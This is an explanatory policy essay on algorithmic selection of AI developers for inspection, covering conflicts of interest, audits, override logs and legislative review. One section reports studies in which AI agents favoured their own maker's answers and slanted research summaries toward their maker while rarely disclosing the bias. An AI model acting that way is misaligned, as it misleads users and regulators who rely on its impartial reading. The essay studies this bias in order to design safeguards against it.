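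The algorithms also made the tax fairer. By law, owners of the most expensive fifth of properties should have paid 8.6% of the property's annual rental value. Officials undervalued these properties so badly that the effective rate was 1.7%, lower than the 3.8% for the cheapest fifth. The more accurate algorithm raised the effective rate for the most expensive fifth to 6.6%. But it tended to overvalue the cheapest properties, so the researchers suggest letting officials value those if the government especially wants to avoid overcharging their owners.

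In a survey of 3,958 owners, 50.3% preferred the algorithm for the region, but only 44.5% preferred it for their own property. Support was highest among owners of expensive properties, who would pay more under it. The best predictor of support was a belief that the algorithm would produce the lower bill, so some owners may have supported it because they misjudged what they would pay.

The valuation method had no significant effect on whether owners said they would pay a hypothetical bill. After the researchers explained that the algorithm gives similar properties similar bills, willingness to pay was 2.9 percentage points higher for the algorithm's bills, a difference of borderline significance. Halving the bill had raised willingness to pay by about 10 points.

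#### Why being singled out is different

Every property owner gets a tax valuation and can compare it with a neighbour's. If a regulator inspects six of 30 AI developers, each of the six has to spend staff time on the inspection while the other 24 do not, and none of the six can see the other developers' scores. A tax office can correct a wrong valuation with a new bill, but a regulator can't give back the weeks a developer spent on an unnecessary inspection. The Dakar survey is therefore weak evidence of whether a developer would accept being selected by an algorithm.

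Surveys can also be a poor guide to what people do. Knebelmann and colleagues cite a finding that 80% of Senegalese tax inspectors favoured using data to select audits. But in the Senegalese audit trial, inspectors were less likely to carry out audits the algorithm had selected than those they had selected themselves.

### Using a language model made by a developer under inspection

An oversight body that uses a language model to read system cards may be relying on a company it inspects. If Anthropic's Claude reads the cards of both Anthropic and OpenAI, OpenAI has reason to question the result.

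*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents favour their own makers. For each question, an agent chose among four answers, all written by one model but labelled as coming from four different models. A fair judge would pick each label 25% of the time. On mathematics questions, Anthropic's Claude Code picked the answer labelled Claude Opus 3, an Anthropic model, 37% of the time and the one labelled GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, 26% of the time. OpenAI's Codex favoured the GPT-4o label over the Claude Opus 3 label on general questions but not on mathematics.

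The bias disappeared when the researchers told both agents to load only the questions and answers, without the labels. A vaguer instruction to load whatever was appropriate for a fair assessment worked for Claude Code but not for Codex.

Officials can't rely on the model to admit its bias. In another test, a user deciding whether to change jobs asked for relevant research. Claude models described the research as more favourable to leaving when the offer came from Anthropic than when the user already worked there. Most of the models tested mentioned a possible bias in less than 1% of their answers. OpenAI's models showed no bias in this test, and Google's showed a slight bias against Google. Betley and colleagues developed most of the tests on Claude models, so they warn against ranking companies on these results. Many of the biases were also small.

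Other evidence suggests that the bias depends on the task and on what the model is told about its identity. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, asked models to match company and model names with good and bad words. GPT-4o showed no preference for its own name when it wasn't told which model it was. It strongly preferred "GPT" when told it was ChatGPT, and "Gemini" when told it was Gemini. Using a different task, *Structured but Fragile* (2026) found no self-preference on average when researchers swapped the names on cyber-defence plans written by four companies' models.

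A regulator should test the exact set-up it plans to use for bias towards or against particular developers. It could score each system card several times under the developer's real name and several times under a competitor's, then compare the averages. Even a small bias matters near a cut-off. If one inspection place remains and two developers would otherwise score 71 and 70, a bias that takes two points off the first developer's score would send inspectors to the second.

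Replacing developers' names with codes before scoring takes little effort, but it works less well on system cards than on short answers. A card also contains product names, familiar tests and a house style, any of which may reveal who wrote it.

Apart from the risk of bias, a company that hosts the model could see the regulator's questions, and perhaps a whistleblower's complaint about the company or a competitor's confidential documents. It could also replace the version of the model that the regulator had tested.

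#### The alternatives and what they cost

| Arrangement | Main benefit | Remaining problem | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model, which the regulator can download and run itself | Documents stay in the building and the version stays fixed | Its maker may also be on the inspection list | Servers and engineers, and perhaps weaker reading |
| Models from several suppliers | No single company determines the score | More companies may see the documents, and the models may make the same mistakes | Several contracts, and work to make scores comparable |
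| In-house model | No AI developer supplies it | It may stop working well when its builders leave | Specialist staff, training data and computing power |
| Officials read a random sample | It can reveal errors in any model | Most documents get no human reading | Staff time |

Open-weight models solve the confidentiality problem but may still be biased. Lehr and colleagues found similar self-preference in four open-weight families (Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral). Meta makes Llama, so a European regulator that used it to read Meta's documents would still have a conflict of interest. Developers could also test their drafts on Llama.

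A regulator that uses models from several companies could exclude each company's model from scoring that company's documents, but this can create a bias. Suppose three models give the same documents average risk scores of 60, 50 and 40. If the regulator excludes the model that gives the highest scores, the average falls from 50 to 45, so its maker's documents look safer than they should. The regulator can avoid this by subtracting each model's usual average from its scores before combining them.

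Building a general language model from scratch would be far beyond a small regulator's means, but the regulator could still train a small model for a narrow task, such as finding the section of a system card on biological risk. Officials would then judge what the section says.

Having officials read a random sample of system cards would take a modest amount of staff time. If 30 developers have three models each, with one system card per model, there are 90 cards. At two days per card, one official could read a random fifth of them in 36 working days. A second, independent reader would bring the total to 72 days, about a third of one person's working year. The readers shouldn't see the selection model's scores before they read the cards.

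A small oversight body would probably do best with an open-weight model, coded names and a random sample read by officials. It could also use a second supplier's model to check developers close to the cut-off, if the contract keeps the documents confidential.

#### What public bodies have done so far

Public bodies have paid more attention to accuracy and data security than to this conflict of interest. DRCF (2026), a forum of four British regulators, describes an AI agent built by the Competition and Markets Authority that goes through online purchases as a customer would. It looks for tricks such as fees that appear only at checkout and helps the authority choose which businesses to pursue. The authority has opened eight investigations and sent advisory letters to 100 other businesses. The regulators also test whether a local model or a frontier model suits sensitive work better, but their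 account doesn't cover what to do when a regulated company makes the model.

American guidance leaves a similar gap. The White House budget office's rules on federal AI use do not apply when an agency assesses an AI application whose provider is a target of enforcement. That exclusion does not extend to using the provider's AI to decide whom to investigate.

Some agencies may be creating conflicts of interest without noticing. *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans* (Ascher, 2026) discusses a plan by the US Department of Transportation to draft regulations with Google's Gemini. Google's parent company also owns Waymo, whose driverless cars the department regulates.

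The EU AI Office is buying much of its technical help from outside. Its €9.08 million tender has six lots, five of them on particular systemic risks, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. One lot went to a consortium led by the research organisation FAR.AI, in which SecureBio will develop tests for biological threats (SecureBio, 2026). This reduces the office's dependence on developers' own tests, provided the contractors don't depend on developers for income. The European Commission calls the independence of outside evaluators critical to the credibility of its system and is developing requirements for it.

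### When an agency loses track of its own models

Nobody can hold an agency accountable for models it has forgotten to list. *Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, shows how the IRS left models off its list.

The IRS's internal inventory listed 126 active uses of AI in June 2025, up from the 10 it reported in August 2022. The IRS had marked 65 of them as too sensitive to publish or as exempt research. Of the other 61, only 25 appeared in the Treasury's public inventory in January 2026.

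The internal list was also unreliable. GAO found that 62 entries each had at least one fault, and that more than a quarter of the uses had no stated benefit. The list left out several tools that help build criminal cases. It also left out the AI that a contractor, ID.me, used to verify taxpayers' identities, because officials hadn't known that ID.me used AI. One entry covered a tool built to select tax returns for research. Two other units had since begun using that tool to choose risk-based audits, but IRS officials saw no need for separate entries because the goals were similar.

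The IRS was losing the people who could fix these problems. Between January and May 2025, its research unit lost 63 employees who worked on AI. The team that oversees AI use lost more than three-quarters of its staff and suspended its quality reviews. About 80% of the AI uses involved contractors, and the procurement office, which manages the contracts, lost over 40% of its staff. One official said the IRS might never deploy a model for prioritising audits because it might have nobody to carry out the audits. Fewer audits would also mean less data for training future models.

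These findings add to the inspector general's conclusion that the IRS couldn't show whether its audit models worked. The IRS agreed to all eight of GAO's recommendations, including a plan to fill the skills gaps.

A small AI oversight body could fit its inventory on one page. The inventory should include tools that officials don't think of as selection models, such as a language model that summarises system cards. If officials start using the summaries to choose which developers to inspect, the tool has become part of the selection, just as the IRS's research tool became part of audit selection.

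Losing staff would hurt a small regulator more than a large one. If only two people understand the selection model, the regulator loses half its expertise in it when one leaves. Each year, someone who didn't build the model should try to reproduce the previous ranking from the saved data and written instructions. Contracts should give the regulator the code and let an auditor examine it.

### Checks that keep the criteria confidential

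New Zealand's Ministry for Regulation's *AI Guidance AI in Regulation* tells regulators that using AI doesn't change their duty to explain decisions. An oversight body can let others test its explanations without publishing the full selection model.

#### Logged overrides

When officials decide to inspect a developer that the model didn't select, or to skip one that it did, they should record the original ranking, the change, the reason and who approved it before the inspection begins. They should also record corrections to the data, since an official could spare a developer by lowering its recorded number of incidents.

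A second official should approve any decision to spare a developer from inspection, because without an inspection nobody learns whether the decision was right. The regulator could enter spared developers in that year's inspection lottery, so that it inspects some of them anyway.

A log of officials' overrides can reveal favouritism quickly. Suppose the model selects the same four developers every year for five years, and officials spare one each year. If they chose at random, a particular developer would have about a 1.6% chance of being spared at least four times. Such a pattern might have a good explanation, but an auditor should ask for it. The auditor should also ask questions if officials never override the model, since they may have stopped thinking about its choices.

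#### An outside auditor

GAO's review shows that an auditor can examine sensitive systems and still report publicly. GAO analysed the full internal inventory, published totals that included the 65 withheld uses, and gave details only of those that could be made public. A supplement, GAO (2026), describes 57 of them.

An auditor of the model that selects developers for inspection would need its weights and data, the override log and the complaints. The auditor could rerun the ranking, check whether swapping developers' names changes the results, and compare the language model's answers with its own reading of some documents. To be credible, it should have no contracts with developers and no part in building the model. The European Court of Auditors, which already audits the Commission, could do these audits for the AI Office if it hired people with the right skills.

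The GAO audit took almost two years. That would be too slow for AI, so the auditor should check each year's six selections soon after the inspections and leave broader questions for a longer review.

#### Yearly results

When the regulator publishes its yearly figures on targeted and random inspections, it should also publish the totals for all years since it adopted the model. Suppose that after five years it has found breaches in eight of 20 targeted inspections and two of ten random ones. The hit rates are 40% and 20%, but if the model were no better than a lottery, a difference at least this large in its favour would still arise by luck about a quarter of the time. The regulator should publish that uncertainty with the totals.

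Results for safety claims would be more informative. If inspectors test five high-scoring claims and two random ones on each of 30 visits over five years, they will have 150 targeted and 60 random results. The published figures should also show how serious the breaches were and how many hours the inspections took.

#### Review by a legislature

Legislators can force a regulator to disclose whether it has the staff to do its job. The AI Office's figure for its safety staff came in a reply to Piotr Müller, a Polish member of the European Parliament. Agence Europe reports that, after revelations about Anthropic's Mythos model, Müller asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules on advanced models.

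Legislators also need to follow up on audits. By December 2025, the IRS had implemented only two of 16 recommendations from three GAO reports on its enforcement and its use of AI. A parliamentary committee could hold a yearly hearing on unfinished recommendations, the number of developers that officials spared from inspection and the results of random inspections. It could hear confidential evidence in private, but it should stay out of decisions about individual developers, because a member with an AI laboratory in their constituency might press the regulator not to inspect it.
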